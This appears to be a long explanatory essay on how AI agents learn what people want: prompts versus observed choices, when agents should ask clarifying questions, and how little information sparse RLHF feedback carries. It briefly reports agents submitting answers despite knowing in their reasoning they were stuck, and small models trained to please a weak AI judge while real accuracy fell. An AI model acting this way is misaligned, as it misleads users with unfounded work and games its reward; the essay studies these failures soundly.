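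Each participant chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. With these choices still on the screen, they then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them. They had reason to write carefully, because the agent's decisions could determine their bonus. Later they chose from 13 new but similar pairs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict these new choices, once from the earlier choices and once from the prompt.

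| What the AI agent received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's prompt | 71% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |

Choices improved on the agent's prior by nine points and prompts by six. The three-point difference is small but statistically significant, and it looks larger relative to those gains. A standard economic model fitted to the same choices predicted 75 percent of the new ones, so the agent was using the choices about as well as could be expected.

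Two choices were enough to match a prompt if they came from the harder pairs or from pairs designed to reveal unusual attitudes to risk. Two choices from easy pairs reached only 68 percent, because most people answer those pairs the same way. Unlike occasional ratings of finished work, these choices covered cases that Ellis and Huang had picked in advance for what they might reveal.

Almost all of this information could be put into words. When Claude turned a person's choices into a prompt, the prompt worked about as well as the choices. People wrote more about the "highest" prize and the "chance" of winning, while Claude wrote more about "expected value". Claude's prompts were also more than six times as long, so some of their advantage over people's prompts may come from length. GPT-5.4 gave similar results overall, but the prompts it wrote were no better than people's.

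The difficulty was greatest for people whose choices do not follow a simple rule. Someone might prefer a certain $30 to an 80 percent chance of $40, yet prefer a 20 percent chance of $40 to a 25 percent chance of $30. The second pair divides the chances in the first by four, so standard theory predicts the same preference in both. Each such reversal went with a drop of 4.1 points in the accuracy of a person's prompt, but only 2.6 points in the accuracy of their choices. A few choices may reveal an attitude to risk that would take many words to explain.

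Choices worked better for 46 percent of participants and prompts for 28 percent, with no difference for the rest. Participants could not tell which worked better for them. When Ellis and Huang asked them to pick one of the two agents to decide for them, 56 percent of those for whom one agent was better picked that agent, which is not clearly better than chance.

The new lotteries closely resembled the old ones, which favours choices over prompts. Someone who has chosen ten hotels for work has shown little about what they want from a family holiday, and an agent may learn more from one sentence. When agents had both the choices and the prompt and the two conflicted, Claude followed the prompt 67 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 49 percent.

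### How widely people differ in giving instructions

In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) gave all participants the same goal, so none of them had to work out what they wanted. Participants wrote one prompt for an AI agent selling a used Toyota and another for an agent buying it, and could run as many practice negotiations as they liked. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so an agreement left $4,000 to divide. Participants' bonuses increased with their agents' gains.

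Results varied at least as much as when people negotiated directly. Participants' characteristics, such as gender and personality, explained about 17 percent of the variation, and the text of their prompts explained 63 percent. *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary by eLLMo, a company that sells simulated customers, reports that 299 people wrote prompts and that who wrote them accounted for about 73 percent of the variation in how agents split the money. Better models made little difference. Imas and colleagues call the ability to get an AI agent to pursue one's goal *machine fluency*, and think it could become a new source of inequality.

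The experiment cannot separate this ability from skill at negotiating. Participants had to write a strategy for the agent, so someone who didn't know when to make a first offer would write a worse prompt even if they expressed themselves perfectly. In the mushroom game's terms, they were writing instructions when a description of the goal might have been enough for an agent that already negotiated well.

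Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found that people's requests had much smaller effects. Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their answers shaped the prompts for the agents that traded for them. Employees who asked for aggressive bargaining did not pay less or sell more often. Their goods sold for about $6 more, but almost entirely because they had named higher asking prices in the interview. The choice of model mattered more. Sellers represented by Claude Opus 4.5 received $2.68 more for the same item than those represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, on an average price of about $20.

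These results are compatible with large differences in machine fluency, because Anthropic measured the effect of one kind of instruction about manner, not of the whole prompt, and the interviews may have evened out people's ability to express themselves. Owners evidently did convey their asking prices, which were clear statements of what the items were worth to them.

The interviews still left gaps, and the agents could not ask their owners further questions. One agent matched its owner's taste but, lacking information about what he owned, bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

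## When the agent should stop and ask

The agent that bought a second snowboard could not check with its owner first. An agent that can ask has to decide what is worth asking about, because every question takes some of the principal's time. Economists have studied the same decision in firms, where an employee facing an unfamiliar problem can pass it to someone who knows more.

### Common problems and rare ones

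Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, asks how a firm should divide knowledge when it is costly to match each problem with someone who can solve it. Production workers should learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the others to specialists. Workers then avoid learning things they would rarely use, and specialists don't spend time on routine problems.

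A simplified version shows when a worker should ask. Suppose workers learn about problems in order, starting with the most common, and a worker who has learned an amount $z$ still cannot solve a fraction $e^{-z}$ of the problems that arrive. Learning costs $c$ per unit, spread over those problems, and each question takes up $h$ of a specialist's time. The cost per problem is

$$cz+he^{-z}.$$

A little more learning costs $c$ and saves $he^{-z}$. The worker should keep learning until the two are equal, when the share of problems passed upward is $c/h$. With $c=0.1$ and $h=0.5$, that share is 20 percent. If better communication halves $h$, the share rises to 40 percent, because the rarer problems are no longer worth learning to solve. If better training halves $c$ instead, the share falls to 10 percent. When $h$ is below $c$, the worker should learn nothing and ask about everything, provided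 each solution is worth more than $h$.

Some evidence suggests that real firms work this way. *Hierarchies, Specialization, and the Utilization of Knowledge* found support for a related model in confidential data on thousands of American law offices in 1992. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg survey later research in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* and describe the empirical work as young but favourable so far.

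An AI assistant is in the worker's position. It has learned from training what people commonly want, and its principal is the specialist in what they want today. So the assistant should ask more when its questions are easy to answer, and less when it can easily learn the principal's habits from stored notes. But the worker in the model always recognizes an unfamiliar problem, whereas an assistant may mistake a rare request for a common one and not ask, however easy the question would be to answer.

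### How many questions are worth asking

*When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) models an assistant that chooses how many questions to ask before it starts work. A user has $n$ yes-or-no preferences that the prompt does not mention. Each user belongs to one of two clusters, one where the typical member would answer "no" to everything and one where they would answer "yes", but departs from that pattern on any given preference with probability $p$. In travel planning, one cluster might want cheap activities and the other expensive ones, with most people making an exception or two.

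The assistant knows how large the clusters are and how often people depart from them. It asks about $k$ preferences, guesses the rest and gets $B$ of them wrong. The user's payoff is $n-k-B$, so each question lowers the payoff as much as a wrong guess does.

Let $n=10$ and $p=0.1$, and suppose the clusters are equally common. If the assistant asks nothing, it gets half the preferences wrong on average, and its expected payoff is 5. If it asks one question, the answer points to the right cluster 90 percent of the time. Each of the nine remaining guesses is then right with probability $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$, so the assistant makes 1.62 errors on average and its expected payoff is $10-1-1.62=7.38$.

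A second question lowers the payoff to 6.56. Two matching answers make the assistant more certain of the cluster, but two conflicting answers leave it with no information about the cluster. Its remaining guesses are still right 82 percent of the time on average, so the second answer helps only with the preference it settles.

The first question is valuable because the assistant can also use the answer to infer preferences it did not ask about. The answer is less informative when people make more exceptions, and in this example no question is worth asking once $p$ is above 1/3. Asking directly which cluster the user belongs to would have an even higher payoff of 8, but Park and colleagues rule this out because clusters may not have recognizable names and people may not want to reveal, for example, how much money they have.

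### Users outside the majority

Now suppose that 90 percent of users belong to one cluster. The table shows expected payoffs when the assistant acts on whatever answers it receives.

| Questions | Equal clusters, average | 90/10 split, average | Majority users | Minority users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | **8.20** | 9.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | **7.38** | 7.38 | 7.38 | 7.38 |
| 2 | 6.56 | 7.02 | 7.14 | 5.98 |

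With the 90/10 split, not asking is best on average. The assistant guesses what the majority wants, so majority users get 9 and minority users get 1. Unlike people who accept a default because explaining is too much trouble, these minority users can't explain unless the assistant asks.

Asking one question would give both groups a payoff of 7.38. Each minority user would gain 6.38 and each majority user would lose 1.62, but there are nine times as many majority users, so the average payoff falls. Believing an unusual answer does not make the assistant's guesses more accurate on average, because the answer is equally likely to come from a minority user or from a majority user making an exception. An assistant that maximizes the average payoff should ask only if the minority is more than about 20 percent of users.

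This result changes if the penalty for asking a question is only 0.3 times the penalty for a wrong guess. The average payoff is then 8.20 with no questions, 8.08 with one and 8.42 with two. Asking one question lowers the average payoff, but asking two raises it because two unusual answers are enough to overcome the assistant's strong prior. With two questions, minority users get 7.38 and majority users get 8.54.

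Park and colleagues also consider an assistant that gives extra weight to low payoffs. It maximizes the average of $U^{1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)$, where $U$ is a user's payoff and a larger $\gamma$ means more concern about inequality. When people make few exceptions, the best number of questions can rise with $\gamma$ at first but eventually falls to zero. Questions cannot improve the worst case, because a user for whom every guess is wrong gets $n-k-(n-k)=0$ however many questions the assistant asks. The assistant can, however, make this case rarer by mixing guesses that suit one cluster with guesses that suit the other.

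A test of the model on real preferences used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, counting each person's top two as liked and the other eight as disliked. Each question lowered the payoff by 0.3 times as much as a wrong guess did. Asking one or two questions did not raise the average payoff, but asking three did, and asking four raised it the most. The best number of questions was nine at $\gamma=5$ and all ten at $\gamma=10$.

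The case for asking about all ten depends on how the assistant guesses. Everyone in the data likes exactly two kinds. If the assistant asked nothing and guessed that each person dislikes all ten, it would make two mistakes per person, for a payoff of 8, while asking about everything yields only 7 for each person. The assistant in the test instead guessed the most likely preferences, which works much better for some people than for others.

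### Whether AI agents recognize a gap

The assistant in this model knows exactly which preferences it has not heard. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 500 bug reports to test whether real agents recognize missing information. GPT-4o rewrote each report as a summary too vague to solve the problem from. Agents received the full report, the summary alone, or the summary and the chance to question a simulated user who had the full report.

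When their instructions required them to ask questions, agents solved up to 74 percent more problems than they did with the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate was 89 percent of what it achieved when given the full report, and Llama 3.1's was 54 percent. Agents could therefore get much of the missing information if they asked for it.

In another test, agents received either a full report or a summary and decided whether to ask. The table shows how often they failed to ask after receiving a summary, and how often they asked despite having the full report. The prompts ranged from neutral to strongly in favour of asking.

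| Model | Encouragement to ask | Missed questions | Needless questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Neutral | 44% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Strong | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Neutral | 81% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Moderate | 9% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Any | 100% | 0% |

Encouragement helped Claude Sonnet 4 distinguish cases where something was missing from cases where nothing was. Llama 3.1 asked almost every time in both cases, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked.

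Agents differed in how well they used questions, even when their instructions required them to ask. Claude Sonnet 4 asked roughly four questions per task and Qwen 3 Coder roughly six, but they learned similar amounts. Claude explored the code first and asked only about what it could not find there, much as Garicano's worker passes on only the problems he or she cannot solve. The simulated user was probably more patient than a real one.

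More recent agents still miss many gaps. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) introduced three to five gaps or contradictions into each of 300 software and database tasks. One task asked for a count of quick pit stops without saying how quick a stop had to be. They kept only tasks that reference models solved at most 5 percent of the time without asking. Agents could ask questions at any point, and a model playing the human supplied a missing fact only if the question was about it. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents solved in at least one of three attempts.

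| Model | Database, full information | Database, questions allowed | Software, full information | Software, questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 67.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 67.3 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 84.7 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 69.1 | 9.4 |

In the database tasks, GPT-5.4 asked questions about 23 percent of the gaps, and Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 percent of them. An agent had to resolve every gap to solve a task, so one with an independent 80 percent chance of finding each of four gaps would have only a 41 percent chance of finding them all. Ordinary work often doesn't require resolving every gap, and the benchmark excludes tasks that a good guess would solve, so these results overstate what agents usually lose by not asking.

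In 45 percent of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as failures of alignment, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. A perfectly aligned agent would do this only if it thought a question would be worse for the user than a wrong answer. These failures are therefore harder to attribute to the communication channel than those in which the agent never noticed a problem.

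The agents in *AM-Bench* ran on newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek v4 Pro, and succeeded on 76.5 percent of tasks with complete instructions. Nobody answered their questions during the test. When an agent asked a question, *AM-Bench* estimates the effect of an answer by replacing that run's result with the agent's average result on complete instructions. This assumes that the answer would have supplied everything missing.

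By this estimate, answers would have raised the success rate from 12.5 to 36.6 percent when the goal was missing and from 19.4 to 29.1 percent when the context was missing. They would have raised it only from zero to 3.2 percent when the constraints were missing, because agents seldom asked about them. An agent cannot easily continue without a goal, but it may not notice that it has not been told about a prohibition.

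How often agents asked also depended on the software that connected the model to its tools. When instructions were incomplete, agents asked in 26.6 percent of runs with a program called NullClaw, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 percent with the three other programs. When an agent doesn't ask, the reason may therefore be how a company built the product as well as how it trained the model.

### Answers that arrive late

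An agent may already have gone wrong by the time it gets the missing facts. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. For example, the user first asked how long a boy would need to prepare for a snowball fight, and only later said how many snowballs he wanted and how fast they melted.

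When the user gave the instruction one piece at a time, scores across 15 models and six kinds of task were 39 percent lower on average than with the complete instruction. When the user put all the pieces in one message, models kept 95 percent of their score with the complete instruction, so rewording explains little of the loss. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93 percent with the complete instruction, 91 percent with all the pieces together and 59 percent with one piece at a time. Models often answered too soon, filled the gaps with assumptions, and kept relying on those early answers after the user supplied the missing facts.

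Reminders recovered part of the loss. GPT-4o scored 77 percent when the user restated everything at the end, and 65 percent when the user repeated all earlier pieces at every turn. These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may recover better. The user in this experiment volunteered the facts, so the models only had to wait for them rather than ask.

Agents that do ask often ask late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models incomplete office tasks and a tool for asking questions. GPT-5.2 used it in 52 percent of sessions, and its first question came 43 percent of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent of sessions, typically about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

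An agent cannot always ask everything at the start, because many gaps become visible only once the work has begun. When Trinh and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 only the description of a database task, its questions covered 11 percent of the gaps, compared with 61 percent when it could also explore the database. The best time to ask is often as soon as the agent finds a gap, before it builds anything on a guess.

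### Training agents to ask

Telling a model to ask when necessary may not be enough. In Li, Wu and Meng's experiments (*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, 2026), models given such instructions either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Li and colleagues instead trained a model with two rewards. One depends on whether the model asks when a request is ambiguous and answers when the request is clear. The other measures how much the user's reply raises the probability that a separate, fixed model assigns to the correct answer.

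*CLEAT* (2026), another trained agent, asked for clarification on 85.6 percent of vague instructions. Its decision whether to ask was correct for 84 percent of all instructions, vague and complete.

Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a much smaller model than those in their main test. They gave it a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward based on the share of gaps it had found. After training, it found more gaps and solved more tasks, and a larger share of its questions were relevant. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and training on software tasks improved its questions on database tasks.

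The rewards reflect a judgment about how much the user's time is worth. If we ignore the final reward, the model gains on average from any question with more than a one in four chance of being relevant, since at one in four the expected gain equals the expected penalty ($0.3\times\tfrac14=0.1\times\tfrac34$). A busy user would want a higher threshold. A developer who trains one model for everybody chooses a single value for users' time, even though that value varies from user to user.

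### How often deployed agents stop

Benchmark designers decide in advance which facts are missing. Usage data show how often questions and interruptions occur in ordinary work, but not how many were necessary. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied the company's programming agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

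New users interrupted Claude in about 5 percent of turns, and experienced users in about 9 percent. Experienced users also let Claude act without step-by-step approval in over 40 percent of sessions, compared with about 20 percent for new users. They seem to have moved from checking every action to stepping in when something looked wrong. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

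| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
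| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

If the 32 percent share holds for both new and experienced users, they interrupt between 1.6 and 2.9 percent of turns to supply context or correct Claude. Some of those interruptions concern plain mistakes that a question would not have prevented. The count may also leave out some wrong guesses, because users cannot interrupt over a guess they never notice. When a user changes the requirements later, no earlier question could have revealed the change.

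Claude classified the reasons itself, and Anthropic warns that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions. A feature that makes Claude plan before it acts may also affect how often it asks. Programming is unusually easy to supervise in this way, because users can run the code and see whether it works.

### Weighing a question against a wrong guess

An agent should ask when a guess would cost more, on average, than a question. If a guess has probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, a mistake costs $L$ and a question costs $h$, the condition is

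$$\varepsilon L>h.$$

Suppose a question takes one minute to answer. If a mistake would take thirty minutes to correct, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 30. If a mistake would take two minutes to correct, the agent should ask only when its guess is more likely to be wrong than right. It should ask before deleting files that nobody can recover, even if it is almost certain that its guess is right.

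How readily an agent should ask also depends on how many requests are incomplete. In tests by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 3.5 with moderate encouragement missed fewer necessary questions than Claude Sonnet 4 with strong encouragement, but it asked many more unnecessary ones. If half of 100 requests are incomplete, Sonnet 3.5 makes 4.5 fewer wrong guesses than Sonnet 4 but interrupts the user 15 more times, so its behaviour is better if a wrong guess is more than 3.3 times as bad as an interruption. If only 10 are incomplete, it makes 0.9 fewer wrong guesses and about 20 more interruptions, so a wrong guess has to be 22 times as bad.

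A wrong guess usually wastes more work the longer the agent builds on it. If a guess at the start of an hour's work has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, and a mistake would ruin everything that follows, asking immediately prevents an average of 12 minutes of wasted work. Asking halfway through prevents only 6. But asking can also delay the work, since the agent may sit idle for an hour if the user has gone to lunch.

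An agent can also state its assumption and carry on, as Wen and colleagues observed some research agents doing. The user can read the assumption in a few seconds and correct a wrong guess before relying on the result. This works well for a draft or a search that the agent can easily repeat. It is much less useful for a payment, because the money may be gone by the time the user reads the assumption.

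## How much sparse feedback can teach

An agent that works without asking can still learn from its principal's reaction to the result. That reaction is often brief, such as a thumbs up or a choice between two drafts. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, AI companies have human raters choose between pairs of answers, train a *reward model* to predict those choices, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

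### What one comparison conveys

A choice between two answers has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information, however long the answers are. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this an "unreasonably uninformative source" for training. The rater may have noticed a wrong date, a cold tone and a missing warning, but the agent learns only which answer the rater preferred.

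Most comparisons carry less than one bit because raters make mistakes. Suppose either answer is equally likely to be the better one, and the rater picks it 75 percent of the time. The agent starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. After the choice it is 75 percent sure, which leaves

$$-0.75\log_2 0.75-0.25\log_2 0.25=0.811$$

bits. The choice has therefore conveyed 0.189 bits, and even five such choices carry less information than one from a perfect rater. A comparison also carries less if the agent could have predicted the result, as the last column shows.

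| Rater's accuracy | Bits if either answer is equally likely to be better | Bits if the agent is already 90% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.47 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| 75% | 0.189 | 0.070 |
| 60% | 0.029 | 0.011 |

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, applies rational inattention to raters. If one answer is better than the other by an amount $g$, and the rater pays attention $a$ to the difference, the rater picks the better answer with probability $1/(1+e^{-ag})$. At $ag=1.10$, the rater is right 75 percent of the time. Halving the attention lowers the accuracy to 63 percent and the information in each choice from 0.189 bits to 0.052. Xing proves that when attention is low, this information falls with the square of attention. A company that gets twice as many comparisons by halving the attention given to each would therefore learn less in total.

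Raters may split evenly because two answers are equally good, or because one is much worse in a way that few raters notice, such as a fluent summary with one false figure. The standard reward model treats both cases as a small difference in quality. Xing argues that confusing the two is most dangerous in safety work, where the differences that matter may be the hardest to see.

### Two stages between a need and its expression

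Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, divides the human side of the channel into two stages. People first form a judgement about what they want, then express it as a rating, a choice or a comment. Each stage can convey only a limited number of bits about the underlying need. The second stage cannot recover information lost in the first, so the stage with the lower capacity limits how much the feedback can convey.

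Suppose a person's judgement contains 6 bits of information about what they need, but the feedback form lets them tick only one of four boxes. The form then conveys at most 2 bits. A blank page could raise this to 6 bits but no further, however much the person writes. Cao expects judgement to be the tighter limit in most cases, but the form is the tighter limit whenever people notice several faults in an answer and can only vote it down.

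Cao uses Fano's inequality, which Mguni and colleagues also apply to prompts, to turn this limit into an error rate. Suppose there are $K$ equally likely needs, no single output suits two of them, and the feedback carries at most $C$ bits. The agent then has at least $\log_2K-C$ bits of uncertainty left when it guesses.

Now imagine someone who knows the true need and tells the agent the rest after its guess. They first say whether the guess was right, which takes at most 1 bit. If it was wrong, they name the true need, which takes at most $\log_2K$ bits. If the agent is wrong a fraction $e$ of the time, this takes at most $1+e\log_2K$ bits on average. Because it always removes the remaining uncertainty,

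$$\log_2K-C\le1+e\log_2K,$$

and rearranging gives

$$e\ge1-\frac{C+1}{\log_2K}.$$

With 1,024 needs and 4 bits, this again gives an error rate of at least $1-(4+1)/10=0.5$. Cao's full version also covers mistakes that cause different losses. If every wrong output causes a loss of at least 0.2, the average loss here is at least 0.1.

The same formula gives the feedback required for a target error rate. To be wrong at most 10 percent of the time, the agent must receive at least 8 bits when there are 1,024 needs and at least 17 when there are about a million. The requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of needs, so in this example it roughly doubles when there are a thousand times as many needs.

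### Whether more labels help

Cao points out that the bound does not depend on the number of labels in the training data, and concludes that more labels alone cannot overcome it. The theorem is correct, but it assumes that the agent gets only one feedback signal about the need it is trying to serve, and that every other label concerns a new, independently drawn need. Those other labels might teach the agent how to interpret feedback, but the bound already assumes perfect interpretation.

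The conclusion changes if the same need persists. Each label can then add up to $C$ bits about it, so $n$ labels carry at most $nC$ bits and the bound becomes

$$e\ge1-\frac{nC+1}{\log_2K}.$$

With 4 bits per signal, a second signal lowers the bound from 0.5 to 0.1, and a third removes it. Xing proves a related bound for comparisons, in which information also adds up over labels. This bound holds even when the learner chooses each question based on earlier answers.

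An agent can still fail when the bound is zero. Ten yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one of 1,024 needs if every answer is correct. If each answer instead has an independent 75 percent chance of being correct, the agent can ask every question equally often and accept the majority answer to each. The table compares the error rate of this method with the bound.

| Labels | Lowest error rate the bound allows | Error rate with majority answers |
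|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.66 |
| 90 | 0 | 0.39 |
| 150 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 210 | 0 | 0.06 |

More labels help an agent learn a lasting need, such as a preference for quiet hotels, but they help with a one-time need only if they are about that need.

The original limit can also hold when a need persists, if all the labels come from one fixed judgement. Suppose someone forms a rough opinion containing 4 bits about what they need, then answers a hundred questions from that opinion. The answers together still carry at most 4 bits about the need, so the error rate never falls below 0.5. Cao's paper treats the judgement stage as independent for each label, so it doesn't model this case, but this case is the best argument for its conclusion. To reduce the error further, the person would have to think again, or the agent would have to consult someone who judges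 the same need differently.

More labels also cannot help when raters never notice a difference, because the labels carry no information about it. Uneven attention can even lead a reward model to the wrong ranking. In an example from Xing, answer A is the best, B is second and C is last. Suppose raters prefer A to B 60 percent of the time, A to C 60 percent and B to C 88 percent, perhaps because C has an obvious fault that they overlook when comparing it with A. The majority is right about every pair. But if each pair comes up equally often, B wins 64 percent of its comparisons and A wins only 60 percent. A model that gives each answer a single score therefore ranks B first, and collecting more labels in the same way only makes this error more certain.

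Xing looked for this kind of inconsistency in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models. About 4.2 percent of the pattern in the votes was inconsistent with any single set of scores, compared with the 2.5 percent expected from chance. The excess is statistically significant but small, and giving each model one score loses only about 0.003 bits of information per vote. The excess may not come from inattention, because combining votes from different people and prompts can produce the same inconsistency.

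Cao also argues that once an agent has learned what the feedback can teach about a need, further training makes it fit the quirks of the feedback. Experiments in *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) fit this description. Oh, Lee and colleagues trained small language models to produce answers that a weak AI judge would prefer. The judge's preference rate for the trained model's answers often exceeded 90 percent, while accuracy on standard tests sometimes fell by more than 10 points.

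### Agreeing on many objectives

Fano's inequality applies to an agent that tries to identify one need. Nayebi's *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025) studies how much people and AI systems must communicate to agree on many objectives at once. The results below come from the version published as *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026).

There are $N$ agents, counting people and AI systems, and $M$ objectives. Each objective gives every possible state of the world a value between 0 and 1. The agents may start with different priors and different information. They agree when, for every objective, any two agents' estimates of its expected value differ by at most $\varepsilon$, with probability above $1-\delta$. The main lower bound assumes honest, perfectly rational agents who have unlimited computing power and know what kinds of information the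 others might have. Nayebi chose these favourable assumptions because anything that is hard for these agents should be at least as hard for real ones.

Even so, for any method of communicating, there are objectives and priors for which the agents must exchange at least a constant multiple of

$$MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits. Naming a number between 0 and 1 to within $\varepsilon$ takes roughly $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits, so the requirement grows like the cost of having every agent send every other agent one estimate per objective. Doubling the number of objectives doubles it, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Greater precision is comparatively cheap, since going from $\varepsilon=1/16$ to $\varepsilon=1/256$ only doubles the cost.

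For one person and one AI system, this growth can be manageable. Ignoring the constant, a thousand objectives at 10 bits each come to 10,000 bits, about as much as a plain text file of 200 words. To convey the same amount through sparse feedback, a rater who is right 75 percent of the time would have to make at least 53,000 comparisons. Communication becomes impractical through any channel if the number of objectives is enormous, for example because every state of the world requires a separate judgement.

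Different priors can raise the cost further. If the agents first build a common prior by a particular standard method, and each bit they exchange can shift their beliefs only by a limited factor, the lower bound becomes a multiple of

$$MN^2\big[D\nu+\log(1/\varepsilon)\big],$$

where $D$ is the number of possible states and $\nu$ measures how far apart the priors are. Twenty yes-or-no features are enough to distinguish about a million states. Nayebi also proves that agreement is always possible, with an upper bound on the number of messages that has a similar term in $D$. Messages as simple as "high", "medium" and "low" are enough to reach it.

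These worst-case results establish that every method requires a lot of communication for some sets of objectives and priors, but they don't show how often those cases arise. If a hundred objectives all depend on three underlying preferences, the agents can discuss those three. If their estimates already agree to within $\varepsilon$, they need no messages. Estimating how much communication a real assistant needs would require data on how people's objectives relate to one another and how much of this the assistant already knows.

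Limited computing power makes the guarantees much weaker. For two agents with one objective, a common prior and very loose standards of agreement, Nayebi's upper bound on the number of computing steps exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. That bound applies to one algorithm, which also has to make the agents almost indistinguishable from perfect reasoners, so it doesn't rule out faster methods. A more informative result is that agents that learn about each other's priors by sampling may need on the order of a million samples to find a difference that involves only a one-in-a-million event. Nayebi therefore recommends checking the cases that matter most for safety instead of covering everything evenly.

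In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) reach more encouraging conclusions by assuming less about how the parties reason. A doctor and an AI model, each with some information the other lacks, take turns predicting a patient's outcome. Their predictions must be right on average over many patients, including among only those patients for whom the two made a particular pair of predictions. The doctor and the model don't have to be perfectly rational or share a prior.

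On all but a fraction $\delta$ of days, the two then agree to within $\varepsilon$ in at most $1/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ rounds. This matches the limit Scott Aaronson proved in 2005 for perfectly rational parties with a common prior. If they predict $d$ numbers at once, the limit is $d$ times as high. If they exchange only the action each would recommend, it falls to $1/(\varepsilon\delta)$, however many predictions the recommendation depends on. With $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$ and 20 numbers to predict, the limit is 20,000 rounds for exchanging predictions and 100 for exchanging recommendations.

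A person and an assistant may therefore need far fewer messages to agree on what to do than to agree on every reason for doing it. However, the doctor and the model can correct their predictions because they receive each patient's outcome, while an assistant may never receive any sign that it misjudged what someone wanted.

### Starting with a better prior

The error rate limit of 0.5 for 4 bits of feedback assumes that all 1,024 needs are equally likely. Suppose half of all requests have the same common need, and the other 1,023 needs share the rest equally. The initial uncertainty falls from 10 bits to 6, and the same derivation gives an error rate of at least $(6-4-1)/10=0.1$. With no feedback, an agent that always guesses the common need is wrong half the time, so a good prior alone gives the same error rate here as 4 bits of feedback could give at best in the original problem.

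Language models learn such a prior from enormous amounts of text before they receive any feedback. Oh and colleagues think this is why their models gained so little from carefully chosen comparisons. In the example, users with less common needs still depend entirely on feedback.

### Choosing better questions

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) measured how much less feedback a system needs when it chooses which comparisons to request. For each prompt, a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters wrote 16 answers. A hundred small networks then predicted which answer a rater would choose from each possible pair, and the system asked about the pair on which their predictions varied most. When the task was to classify the sentiment of a comment, it asked raters to choose between "positive" and "Neutral" rather than between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

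This system performed as well with fewer than 20,000 comparisons as a conventional one trained on 200,000. Since 20,000 comparisons carry at most 20,000 bits, the conventional system needed on average no more than about 0.1 bits from each of its comparisons to perform this well. The rest was noise, repetition or information that did not affect performance.

Part of the saving came from updating the model after every 64 choices, so that later questions were about its current answers. Asghari and colleagues also predict that a million labels will eventually be as effective as a billion, but this thousandfold gain is an extrapolation. In the experiment, a larger AI model trained on real human choices simulated the raters. Real raters may be less consistent, especially if the system keeps giving them difficult pairs to compare.

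Oh and colleagues found no such benefit when they compared random pairs with pairs chosen by an algorithm, using models of up to 7 billion parameters and AI judges. The chosen pairs gave no statistically significant improvement in how often the judges preferred the trained model, and each cycle of questions and training took about 20 times as long.

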